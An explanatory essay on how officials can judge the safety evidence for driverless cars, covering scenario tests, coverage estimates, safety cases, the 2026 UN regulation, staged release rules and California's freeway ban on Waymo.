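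Suppose a car is travelling at 25 metres per second, about 56 mph, when a slower vehicle moves into its lane and then holds its speed. The testers consider gaps of 5 to 30 metres and closing speeds of 5 to 15 metres per second. If they try every multiple of five, they have 18 concrete scenarios. A driver who reacts after ρ seconds and then brakes at b avoids a crash if the gap is at least

d = vρ + v² / 2b

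where v is the closing speed. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) describes a model driver from a UN regulation who reacts in 0.35 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) uses the same maximum braking, but reaction times that average 0.92 seconds. The table compares both with an invented car that reacts in 0.5 seconds and also brakes at 6 m/s².

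| Closing speed | UN model driver needs | Tested car needs | Driver with 0.92-second reaction needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 3.8 m | 4.6 m | 6.7 m |
| 10 m/s | 11.8 m | 13.3 m | 17.5 m |
| 15 m/s | 24.0 m | 26.3 m | 32.6 m |
| Crashes avoided, out of 18 | 12 | 11 | 8 |

The car fails against the UN model because of one scenario. With a gap of 25 metres and a closing speed of 15 m/s, the model driver avoids a collision by one metre, while the car hits the other vehicle at a closing speed of about 4 m/s (9 mph). The same car passes comfortably when compared with the model driver who reacts more slowly. An official who reads that a car "matched a careful human driver" should therefore ask what reaction time that driver was assumed to have.

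The choice of quantities also matters. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the UN model driver needs 11.8 metres when a vehicle cuts in, but 24 metres if that vehicle also brakes at 3 m/s². None of the 18 scenarios includes this braking.

Somebody must also decide where the ranges end. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) limits evaluation to events that are both reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Excusing a car from crashes that nobody could avoid makes sense, but a company can make its own test easier by narrowing the range of "foreseeable" cut-ins. The official should therefore also ask what traffic data the range came from and how many real cut-ins fell outside it.

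### Why a pass rate is not a crash rate

The hypothetical car avoided a crash in 11 of 18 scenarios, or 61%. If the testers added 82 easy cut-ins with long gaps and the car avoided a crash in all of them, its score would rise to 93% even though it was no safer.

*A Quantitative Method* counted 297 cut-ins in 63 hours of driving, or 4.7 an hour. If the car crashed in 39% of real cut-ins, it would crash nearly twice an hour. But most cut-ins in real traffic are much gentler than the ones in the test. If only one in a million were bad enough to make this car crash, it would have one such crash in about 212,000 hours. The test results would be the same in both cases, because they don't include the probability of each scenario.

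Kusano and colleagues at Waymo write that the scenarios in the company's catalogue aren't weighted by how often they occur, and that the aim isn't to estimate a crash rate. They also avoid adding many scenarios that are very easy or impossible, since those wouldn't help to tell a good driver from a bad one. This makes the comparison more informative, but it makes the pass rate even less representative of what happens on the road.

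### Waymo's tests against an always-attentive driver

Waymo compares its software with a model of an idealized driver who is sober and always looking at the danger. The company fitted the model's response times to recordings of real drivers who were watching the road, and it uses a stricter response time for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists. The model can brake, or brake while swerving left or right, and Waymo counts whichever response has the best outcome.

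Before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo ran more than 13,000 scenarios in simulation, 48% of them involving a pedestrian or cyclist. It sorted them into 35 groups by type of conflict. In every group, the software had to have no more collisions than the model and no more events likely to cause serious injury. Kusano and colleagues report that the software met this criterion, but not by how much.

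Grouping the scenarios is a sensible precaution, because it prevents good results with cars from offsetting bad ones with pedestrians. The simulation was also fairly realistic. Waymo built most scenarios from sensor data recorded on a test track, and repeated about 70 on the track with dummies to check that the simulator didn't undercount collisions.

Although there are 13,000 tests, they cover only surprises caused by other road users, so they exclude cases such as a car driving unprompted into a closed construction zone. They also exclude sensor failures, which Waymo tests separately, and any second crash that follows an emergency manoeuvre, such as a rear-end collision after hard braking.

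### Replaying fatal crashes

Waymo's simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler use scenarios that really happened. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) began with all 107 fatal crashes there between 2008 and 2017. An outside engineering firm, which didn't know what the work was for, reconstructed the 91 that had usable records. After excluding motorcycles, heavy lorries and roads where its cars didn't operate, Waymo had 72 crashes left.

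The software took the place of each eligible driver in turn, 52 who had caused the conflict and 39 who had to respond to it. It avoided the crash in all but seven cases, each of them in the responding role. It made four of those crashes less severe, and in the other three another vehicle hit it from behind.

These results are less impressive than they sound, because the sample contains only crashes that the original drivers failed to avoid. Some of those drivers were drunk or distracted, so an ordinary careful driver would have avoided many of the same crashes. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues later made a fairer comparison in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*. They took the 16 cases in which the software had to brake or swerve hard, and put the model of an always-attentive driver in the same place at the same speed. The software avoided 12 crashes and reduced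 the risk of serious injury by 93%, while the model avoided 10 and reduced the risk by 84%.

A difference of two crashes is weak evidence, because if the two drivers were equally good, the software would do better in both of those cases a quarter of the time. The injury estimates are more convincing, because the software did better in all six cases where either driver crashed, which would happen by luck only one time in 64. It did better mainly because it responded earlier.

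This comparison leaves out defensive driving, the skill that mattered most. Of the 36 crashes that the responding driver had some chance of avoiding, the software avoided 20 without any emergency manoeuvre, through ordinary defensive driving such as slowing down early. The model started from the software's position and speed, so it benefited from this driving too. The Japanese framework also leaves anticipation out of its evaluation. It treats the ability to anticipate hazards, such as a load that looks likely to fall from the vehicle ahead, as a matter for competition between carmakers. An official who relies on a catalogue of emergencies should therefore look for separate evidence of defensive driving.

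Scanlon and colleagues (2026) prepared a version for SAE, an engineers' society, that has the same figures. The software it describes dates from 2021 or earlier. The road record is much better evidence about Waymo's current cars.

### What "coverage" can mean

Companies often say that their tests cover the operational design domain, which can mean at least three things. One is that the catalogue includes every known type of crash. Waymo checks its list against US crash databases, and the Japanese carmakers check theirs against German, American and Japanese records. These checks are worth doing, but the records contain only human drivers' crashes.

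Coverage can also mean trying every combination of conditions. *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (Proma, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) describes a warehouse vehicle's surroundings with four yes-or-no questions: whether it is passing through a door, and whether there is an obstacle, a person or another vehicle nearby. That gives 16 combinations, which is manageable. Twenty such questions would give more than a million, and describing a city street would take far more than 20. The method also drops any combination that doesn't come up in testing, which can make the remaining set look complete. Proma and colleagues acknowledge this problem for rare but dangerous situations.

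For an official, the most important measure of the catalogue's coverage is the share of situations on the road that belong to a type it includes. Nobody can list the missing types, but it is possible to estimate how often the car will meet one.

### Estimating how much is missing

The Good-Turing estimate, named after the British codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the types of situation that have appeared exactly once. If a company has logged n situations and sorted them into types, any situation whose type appears only once would have been new to someone who had seen only the rest of the log. The share of situations that would have been new in this way is the number of types seen once divided by n.

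The algebra gives the same answer. If type i has probability pᵢ and the situations are independent, then

chance that the next situation is new = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^n

expected number of types seen exactly once = Σ n pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1)

Dividing the second line by n gives the first line with n − 1 in place of n. One observation among thousands makes almost no difference, so

chance that the next situation is new ≈ (types seen exactly once) / n

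Suppose a company has logged 10,000 conflicts with other road users, and 50 types appear exactly once. The chance that the next conflict is of a new type is about 50/10,000, or 0.5%. If the fleet has 1,000 conflicts a day, about five of them will at first be of a type the company has never seen.

A catalogue that misses only half a percent of the conflicts a car meets on the road can still miss the types that cause most of its crashes. Suppose the car crashes in one in a million conflicts of the types in the catalogue, because engineers have practised on them, and in one in 100 of any other type. The types missing from the catalogue would then cause 98% of its crashes.

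The estimate has other limits:

- It depends on how finely somebody sorts the log. Treating all cut-ins as one type removes many types seen once, and recording every gap to the nearest centimetre would make nearly every cut-in new.
- It applies only to the conditions that produced the log. Waymo's cars were 50 times as likely to meet a crowd of more than 20 pedestrians in San Francisco as in suburban Chandler, so a log from Chandler would have been a poor guide.
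- It assumes independence. If a parade takes 20 people on stilts past the car in one afternoon, the log contains 20 examples of something that has really come up once. Counting occasions instead of people would help.
- It can't rule out very rare types. If no type appears exactly once, the estimate is zero, but a type that makes up one in 10,000 conflicts still has a 37% chance of being absent from a log of 10,000.

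Waymo has published a more direct measurement. Before the San Francisco and Phoenix launch, its staff reviewed 419 events in which a test driver had taken over and a simulation suggested that the car would otherwise have crashed while responding to another road user. The catalogue had no equivalent for 106 of them (25%). Nearly half of the missing events involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways, which is common, but in unfamiliar ways. The events reviewed were unusually difficult, so the 25% figure doesn't apply to driving as a whole. But Waymo had more than ten years of road testing and its catalogue still had these gaps, which is a good reason to doubt that any catalogue is complete until it has been compared with new road data.

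Waymo added scenarios for the missing events. That improves the catalogue, but measuring how much is still missing would take a new batch of events, because the same 419 were used to fill the gaps.

### Tuning to the test

A catalogue built from past crashes will contain the mistakes that people make, but not those that only software makes. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that the Chandler crashes may not represent the crashes a widely used driverless fleet would have, and that judging the system by the Chandler crashes alone would risk fitting its design too closely to them.

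Developers can also tune their software to the catalogue, even without meaning to. Suppose a version that isn't good enough has a 10% chance of passing because its quirks happen to suit the scenarios. If the company tests 20 such versions and their results are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one will pass. Waymo keeps its scenarios fixed so that its engineers can compare releases, but this increases the risk of tuning. An official can reduce the risk by holding back some scenarios, choosing new values within the agreed ranges for each application, and never reusing a scenario once the company has seen it. If a car does much better on the published scenarios than on the secret ones, the published result is weak evidence that the car is safe.

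### Asking AI to write the scenarios

Language models can now produce scenarios much faster than people can. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (October 2026), Hodge, Paterson and Alexander describe a system that runs on a laptop. One model reads the requirements and a description of the robot and its surroundings, then writes a scenario. A second model criticises it, and the first revises it. A simulator runs and scores the scenario, and the system then either writes variations on it, if it caused trouble, or tries something new. Hodge and colleagues report that the system found more rare cases and more hazards than the methods they compared it with.

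Using one model to write scenarios and another to criticise them is useful for finding faults, and each fault comes with a record that engineers can trace. The method is much weaker as evidence of coverage, because finding more hazards doesn't show how many remain. Invented scenarios also come without probabilities, so the results still can't be turned into a crash rate. Both models may miss the same hazards, since both were trained on what people have written.

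A search for strange situations can also miss ordinary ones. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90% of autonomous vehicle crashes involved no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand. A company that uses AI to extend its catalogue could test the AI on events like Waymo's 106, by giving it only the information available before those events and counting how many of them it generates. If it generates many scenarios with overturned lorries but none with a car backing out of a driveway, the longer catalogue won't be much more representative of what the car will encounter.

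## Combining the evidence in a safety case

A driverless taxi company usually has several kinds of evidence, each with a gap that another may fill. A safety case brings them together to support a decision about one system in one place. Britain's nuclear, rail and offshore oil industries have used safety cases for decades, and some AI companies now write them for general-purpose AI. A good one has four parts:

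- a claim, precise enough that it could turn out to be false;
- the evidence, such as test results and crash records;
- an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim;
- the doubts that remain, and what the company has done about each.

The argument deserves the closest reading, because two companies can draw very different claims from the same test results.

### A small case for a driverless taxi

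Suppose a company wants to open a service in a new city with version B of its software. Version A has driven 20 million driverless miles in a similar city and had 16 injury crashes. Human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles in both cities, and the company claims that version B will have fewer. The main difference between the cities is that the new one has trams.

Version A's rate is 0.8 injury crashes per million miles. Allowing for luck, the company can say with 95% confidence that its true rate is below 1.2. It then runs both versions in the same simulated traffic and concludes that B crashes at most 1.2 times as often as A. Finally, it tests B in scenarios with trams, estimates how often the cars will meet one, and concludes that trams will raise the crash rate by at most half. Together these give an upper limit of

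1.2 × 1.2 × 1.5 = 2.2 injury crashes per million miles

This is well below four, so it supports the claim. If careful drivers crash half as often as average, it would not support a claim that the car is as safe as a careful driver.

Any of the three steps could be wrong. Suppose the assessors put the chance of error at 5% for the road record, 5% for the comparison of versions and 10% for the trams. The chance that at least one is wrong can't exceed the sum, 20%, however the errors are related. The assessors can therefore be at least 80% confident in the limit of 2.2.

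Setting out the case this way also shows that the company would improve it most by keeping its cars off streets with trams. The limit would then fall below 1.5 and the doubt to 10%, and the smaller service would also meet the stricter claim about careful drivers.

The proof doesn't appear in the multiplication. It supports a narrower claim, that version B keeps a safe following distance.

| Evidence | What the others can't provide | Main doubt |
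|---|---|---|
| Road record | Real people, real sensors and hazards nobody listed | Older software, and no trams |
| Simulation | A comparison of the two versions over millions of miles before release | Simulated people may not react like real ones |
| Proof | Every speed and gap in the stated range | Brakes or roads may be worse than assumed |
| Scenario tests | A close look at how the car behaves around trams before it meets a real one | Somebody chose the scenarios, and they have no probabilities of their own |

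### When a second line of evidence helps

In the taxi example, the steps form a chain, so each one adds doubt. A company can also support the same claim in two separate ways, so that the claim still has support if one fails. Engineers call this a multi-legged argument. If each leg has a 10% chance of being unsound and the two are independent, the chance that both are unsound is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%.

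Legs often have something in common, though. Suppose the company's simulator and its scenario tests both rely on the same model of how pedestrians move. Let s be the chance of a flaw that ruins both legs, and u the chance that something else ruins a given leg when there is no shared flaw. If each leg still has a 10% chance of being unsound, then

chance that both are unsound = s + (1 − s)u², where u = (0.1 − s) / (1 − s)

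| Chance of a shared flaw | Chance that both legs are unsound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 5.3% |
| 9% | 9.0% |

More evidence of the same kind adds little to a safety case. If there is a 5% chance that the lines of evidence share a flaw, adding a third that relies on the same pedestrian model as the first two reduces the doubt only from 5.3% to 5.0%. Three independent lines of evidence would reduce it to 0.1%. A long safety case can therefore be weaker than a short one, and officials should ask which data, models and assumptions the lines of evidence share.

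In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood adapt the idea of using diverse arguments from software that runs several versions of one program. Butler and Finelli's warning about shared mistakes therefore applies to these arguments too.

*The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) calculates how much a second leg might help in an idealised example that combines statistical testing of a safety system with a verification argument. In one reasonably plausible case, the second leg cut the doubt to a third of its original level. If the doubt starts at 10%, that leaves about 3%, still well above the 1% that independence would give.

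They also found that a second leg can sometimes lower confidence even when its results are entirely favourable. This can happen when those results cast doubt on something both legs depend on. If a fleet reported 20 million miles without a single crash, not even a minor one caused by another driver, an official should suspect that its crash reporting is broken. Any other part of the case that uses the same logs would then look weaker too.

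A proof can combine more favourably with test results. Littlewood (2000), in *The use of proof in diversity arguments*, considers a complex main system with a very simple backup. Suppose a car's main software gets dangerously close to the vehicle in front once in 100,000 miles, and a small emergency braking program comes with a proof that it will always prevent a crash. If the assessors see a 2% chance that the proof or its assumptions are wrong, the expected crash rate is at most one in five million miles. They only have to judge whether the simple program is correct, rather than assume that two complicated programs fail at different times. However, a wet road could make the proof's braking assumption false just when the main software is performing badly.

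### UL 4600 and what Waymo has published

The best-known standard for these documents is UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020. Koopman was its main author. The standard requires an independent assessment and a safety case for the whole vehicle, including maintenance and supporting services. It contains long lists of hazards and common mistakes, and for many of them the company has to address the item or explain why it doesn't apply. It doesn't prescribe particular tests or technologies, or set an acceptable crash rate.

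These lists probably include much that a development team would otherwise forget, but conforming to the standard doesn't mean a car is safe enough. The company chooses the level of risk it claims to have reached, and somebody else has to decide whether to accept that level.

Under UL 4600, a company also has to attach measurements to its claims and keep tracking them after release. The European Commission tested two such measurements on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle rules. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle in front correctly identified the crash about 88% of the time, and the time left before a collision did so about 83%. Those measurements are accurate enough for an early warning but not to replace a count of crashes.

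*Building a Credible Case for Safety*, a 2023 paper by Favarò and colleagues at Waymo, describes the company's approach. The main claim is the absence of unreasonable risk. Under that claim, Waymo sorts hazards by whether they come from the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour or the running of the service. Staff check the argument from the top down, to see whether the smaller claims together support the main one, and from the bottom up, to judge how far to trust each piece of evidence. They repeat the assessment as the software and the service change.

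The structure is sensible, and it helps that it covers how the service is run, since stalled cars and blocked fire engines may have little to do with how well a car steers. But the paper explains only how Waymo builds its case and doesn't include the case, so outsiders can't see which doubts the company recorded about construction zones before its cars began driving into them.

### The United Nations regulation

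On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving. It approved two texts because countries belong to two different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval, such as Japan and the members of the European Union. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides what to do with it.

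Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected it to take effect about a month after the vote, but the United Nations' treaty notice (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will count as adopted and take effect at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027.

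The template has no automatic effect in US law, and the United States almost certainly won't copy it into its own rules, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley. NHTSA has begun updating its voluntary guidance and may add a chapter on safety cases. It is taking comments until July 2027.

Both texts require much the same from a manufacturer:

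- a system for managing safety over the vehicle's whole life, with audits;
- a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence;
- tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, with reasons to trust the simulator;
- monitoring and reporting of safety problems after release.

The car must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Sidley's lawyers note that the template sets no numerical performance requirements. Authorities can examine the safety case and ask for more tests, but they must judge for themselves how much evidence is enough.

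Tests alone can't settle whether a system is safe enough, because some requirements have no clear pass or fail. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) notes that an older UN rule on automated lane keeping mixes pass-or-fail requirements with softer ones, such as that the car shall "aim to" stay stable in its lane so as not to confuse other drivers. For the softer ones, the manufacturer has to show how the car responds in relevant scenarios and argue that the response is good enough.

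Much will therefore depend on the people who review the case. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that Switzerland asked in January which authorities must meet the draft's competence requirements. The British representative replied that the requirements apply to the authority that grants an approval, not to the authorities that receive it. A country may then have to admit cars based on a review by another country's experts, and a company could apply wherever the review is easiest. Shared guidance could narrow the differences between reviews, and draft guidance that covers the structure of a safety case went to the forum's November session.

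The consumer group Consumer Reports (2026) supported requiring a safety case in its comments to NHTSA, but wanted objective criteria for comparing a car with a careful driver. It warned that without independent evaluation, a safety case could become a "documentation exercise" in which only the manufacturer decides whether the car is safe enough. Something similar had already happened with a military aircraft.

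### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely leaked onto a very hot air pipe, a danger that had been in the design for decades. The Nimrod's safety case, which BAE Systems had finished less than two years earlier, had missed this danger.

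In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an investigation for the British government, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave called the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who prepared it widely assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork to confirm this. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to its customer when it handed the work over.

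The main objection to safety cases in general is that a company that sets out to argue its system is safe will look for supporting evidence and find it. Nimrod is only one case, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but driverless car companies could make the same mistake. A fleet with a good record over hundreds of millions of miles may well be safe, but that record may also lead its engineers to stop looking hard for rare faults.

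Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, but he recommended calling them "risk cases", to direct attention to what could go wrong, and making them short and easy to understand. He also wanted the people who know and operate the equipment to do more of the work on them.

### Making people look for what is wrong

Independent review is the usual remedy, but it failed for the Nimrod. Haddon-Cave found that the independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, had approved the work without checking it properly. A reviewer needs time, access and a reason to find faults. An official can help by choosing the reviewer and asking for the strongest argument against release, rather than an opinion on whether the documents are complete.

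Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method makes this search part of the case. Next to each claim, developers write down every doubt that could defeat it. They then answer each doubt, change the system, or record the doubt as a risk that somebody has to accept. For Waymo's cars, one such doubt might have been that earlier fixes for closed construction zones did not work. Developers can also write a counter-case, which argues that the system is unsafe.

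The method also makes people ask whether they would have seen the same evidence if the claim were false. Suppose a safe car passes a published set of scenarios 99% of the time, and an unsafe car passes it 80% of the time because its developers tuned it to the set. An assessor who was 50% sure that a car was safe should be only 55% sure after it passes. If safe cars also pass a secret set 99% of the time but unsafe cars pass it only 20% of the time, a pass on that set would instead raise the figure to 83%.

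*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) adds a way to calculate how much confidence an argument provides, based on how it divides claims into smaller ones. The calculation helps find the weakest step, such as the one about trams in the taxi example. The final percentage is less trustworthy, because people estimate the starting figures by judgement, and a company eager to release its system can choose optimistic ones.

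There is little direct evidence that any of this prevents accidents, which are too rare to easily compare systems with and without recorded doubts. The best support comes from psychology. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston gave mixed evidence about the death penalty to students with strong views on it. Telling students to be fair and unbiased did little to reduce their bias. The bias largely disappeared when they had to ask themselves whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had found the opposite. Engineers with a launch date are in a very different situation from these students, but the experiment suggests that a specific instruction to look for the opposite works better than a general one to be objective.

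An official can also test the reviewers by having errors planted in a copy of the safety case, such as a crash rate with the wrong mileage or a proof that applies only to last year's brakes. Suppose the reviewers find 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60%, along with nine real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the case had about 15 real errors and the reviewers missed six. Real errors are probably harder to find, since the people who wrote the case missed them too, so six is more likely to be too low than too high.

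## Releasing in stages and withdrawing permission

The best evidence that a driverless service is safe comes from public use, but officials need some evidence before they can permit that use. Staged release addresses this problem by letting a company expand its service in steps, each dependent on the results of the last. The first step puts so few people at risk that modest evidence can justify it, and the miles driven help to justify the next. Officials have to decide in advance which results would allow the next step and which would send the company back to an earlier one.

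### What each stage can show

California requires companies to test autonomous vehicles with a safety driver, then without one, before they can apply to deploy them. Light vehicles must cover 50,000 miles in each testing phase (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). After that, companies usually start with a few riders in a small area.

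| Stage | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | How often a person takes over, and why | Whether the car would have coped alone |
| Empty car | Whether it can stop safely by itself and get help from remote staff | What happens when passengers get in and out |
| A few riders | Pick-ups, drop-offs and emergencies with people on board | The injury rate, because the mileage is small |
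| Wider area | New kinds of road, and enough miles to measure an injury rate | The death rate, and any road or weather still excluded |

Fifty thousand miles is too short to measure a crash rate, so the early stages are mainly useful for finding out what goes wrong. Companies report each time a safety driver takes over, and California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) covers more than nine million test miles in a year. But nervous drivers take over more often than relaxed ones, so the reasons for takeovers are more useful than the total number.

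Waymo moved through the stages slowly. Its first California permit for driverless testing, in 2018, covered parts of Mountain View and four neighbouring towns. The company planned to expand "as we gain confidence and experience", according to Automotive Fleet. Passengers in California couldn't take freeway trips until November 2025 (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

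It also helps to change one thing at a time. In August, the California Public Utilities Commission (2026) approved a wider service area for Waymo and a new vehicle, the Ojai, in the same letter. If a company started running a new vehicle on new streets and injuries rose, it would be hard to tell which change was responsible. Running the new vehicle on familiar streets first would avoid this.

### How large the next stage can be

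Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, calculated how much more driving a clean record can justify. Their assessor starts with a probability P that the system has no dangerous fault. Like Zhao and colleagues, they assume nothing else about the prior and use whichever prior consistent with P gives the worst forecast. The worst case is a fault rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but common enough to show up in the next stage.

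Let k be the next stage's mileage divided by all the mileage so far, and let x be the chance that a faulty system would have had a clean record up to now. Then

chance of a mishap in the next stage = (1 − P)(x − x^(k+1)) / (P + (1 − P)x)

The numerator is the chance that the system is faulty, has survived so far and fails in the next stage. The denominator is the chance of a clean record so far, whether or not there is a fault. The assessor doesn't know x, so they use the value that makes the result largest. If P is 90% and the next stage is three times as long as everything before it, that value is about 0.62, which gives a 4.9% chance of a mishap in the next stage.

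| Next stage, compared with all driving so far | Prior belief needed for 95% confidence in no mishap |
|---|---|
| One-fifth as long | 50% |
| Half as long | 72% |
| Equally long | 82% |
| Three times as long | 90% |
| Ten times as long | 93% |
| A hundred times as long | 95% |

An assessor who starts at 90% could therefore allow six million more miles after two million clean ones. If those were also clean, the total would be eight million, and the next stage could be 24 million. The record adds a good deal to the prior belief when the steps are small, but almost nothing when the next stage is a hundred times the distance already driven.

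A growing fleet reaches the limit sooner than its owners may expect. Suppose the assessor allows the next stage to cover five times the mileage of the record so far. With a fixed number of cars, two clean months justify another ten. If the company adds cars at a steady rate, total mileage grows with the square of time, so one clean year justifies only √6 − 1 (about 1.45) more years. In another of the paper's examples, a company quadruples production after five years, and the period it can be confident about drops from 7.2 years to 4.5. A permit that limits each stage in miles avoids this problem, because adding cars doesn't change the limit.

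The result doesn't justify starting operation. With no record, an assessor who is 90% sure that there is no dangerous fault can't be 95% sure of a clean first stage, which is a good reason to put a safety driver in the car. The assessor also needs evidence for the 90%, and assessments made before operation can be very wrong. Bishop and colleagues mention that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket, despite expensive development and checking. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as further examples.

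The 2022 paper acknowledges that a car in city traffic can't believably be free of dangerous faults. The assessor can instead believe that the crash rate is too low to matter over the next stage, but this works only if the stages are short. The method also assumes that the software and the conditions stay the same, so it can justify putting more cars on the same streets but not moving them onto freeways, however many miles they have driven in town without incident.

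A single mishap also removes all the confidence the method provides, and even a very safe fleet will have one eventually. A fleet with a tenth of the human rate of serious crashes would have only a 50% chance of driving 32 million miles without one. After the early stages, an official needs a rule that allows for some crashes.

### How many crashes should halt expansion

Human drivers would have about 2.1 serious crashes, meaning ones that kill or seriously injure somebody, in 10 million miles on the streets where Waymo operates. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that robotaxis have to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers if they are to expand. A fleet ten times as safe would average 0.21 serious crashes over the same distance. If crashes are independent, three possible rules for the next 10 million miles would have the following results.

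| Halt expansion after | Chance of halting a fleet ten times as safe as human drivers | Chance of missing a fleet as dangerous as human drivers | Chance of missing a fleet twice as dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 serious crash | 19% | 12% | 1% |
| 2 serious crashes | 2% | 37% | 7% |
| 3 serious crashes | 0.1% | 64% | 20% |

A limit of two is probably the best choice. A limit of one would halt nearly a fifth of very safe fleets, and a limit of three would miss most fleets that are no better than human drivers. A limit of two still has a 37% chance of missing such a fleet, which is high, but the chance falls to 5% if the official applies the rule to three successive blocks of 10 million miles. Over ten blocks, a very safe fleet would have an 18% chance of at least one unnecessary halt. This is tolerable if a halt means a few weeks of investigation, but not if it ends the programme.

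The first crash is worth investigating even though it doesn't trigger the rule, and its timing helps show how safe the fleet is. A first serious crash after half a million miles is about nine times as likely to come from the fleet that matches human drivers as from the one that is ten times as safe. If the first crash comes just before 10 million miles, it is only about 1.5 times as likely.

Injury crashes are a much more reliable test. Human drivers would have about 38 in the same distance, and a fleet with Waymo's record would have about seven. A rule that halts expansion at 20 injury crashes would wrongly halt a fleet like Waymo's less than once in 10,000 blocks, and would fail to halt a fleet as dangerous as human drivers less than once in 1,000. Using both rules is best, because a fleet could cause few minor injuries and still have a fault that kills people at high speed.

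A large fleet can drive the distance set by a rule before officials know how serious its crashes were. RAND's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars would take about five and a half months to drive 10 million miles. Waymo now does so in less than a month, and the police reports that establish how serious a crash was may take longer to arrive. Until they do, an official can treat crashes of unknown severity as serious.

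Halting expansion is the mildest response. A regulator can also require safety drivers again, close certain roads to the fleet, or suspend the permit. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* describes a faster measure for emergencies, in which electronic requests direct a company's fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. All of these measures depend on somebody being able to take the system out of use, which isn't possible for every AI release.

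### California takes Waymo off the freeways

On 18 May 2026, Waymo cars drove into active freeway construction zones. The company paused freeway rides nationwide, and in June it recalled about 4,000 robotaxis for a software update. It began gradually resuming freeway rides in late July.

The update didn't solve the problem. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars on Interstate 280 during a traffic break, in which police slow the traffic behind them. Potter reports that an officer swerved in front of the car to slow it down.

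The DMV's freeway ban followed on 11 November and also covered driverless testing. The department called Waymo's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident had involved no injuries or collisions. It also paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, but kept testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel. It continued its surface-street service, which provides more than half a million rides a week.

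Neither of the crash-count rules above would have led to this order, because the cars hadn't hit anyone. But the absence of a collision is weak evidence that the behaviour was harmless. Even if the three entries on Route 101 were independent, they would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a collision risk as high as 63% per entry. Waymo's average record can't show whether the behaviour was harmless either, because it excludes freeways. When a behaviour is plainly dangerous and keeps happening, a regulator can act on it long before there are enough injuries to measure.

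Highway speeds are another argument for the order. In TechSpot's *Waymo pulls driverless cars from highways nationwide after California ban*, the law professor Matthew Wansley points out that robotaxis also meet roadworks and police on city streets, but it is far easier to kill someone at 65 mph than at 25. The order was also narrow, leaving most of the service running. Koopman considered it firmer than regulators' usual treatment of this industry.

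There is also a reasonable case against the order, which closes all freeways to Waymo's cars at all hours, including long stretches without roadworks. Wansley accepts that freeways are in principle simpler than local roads because they have no pedestrians, cyclists or cross traffic. Some riders will take longer trips on surface streets, where there are more pedestrians and cyclists, and others will use the freeway with a human driver. If Waymo's cars are as much safer than human drivers on freeways as they are in town, the order could cause more injuries than it prevents. Nobody can check this until Waymo publishes its freeway figures. The DMV could have closed only the stretches with roadworks, but the cars would then have needed accurate, current information about every closure.

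The DMV's decision still looks right, mainly because Waymo had already had a chance to fix the fault. When the fault recurred about three months after freeway rides resumed, the DMV had reason to doubt both the repair and Waymo's ability to tell whether a repair had worked.

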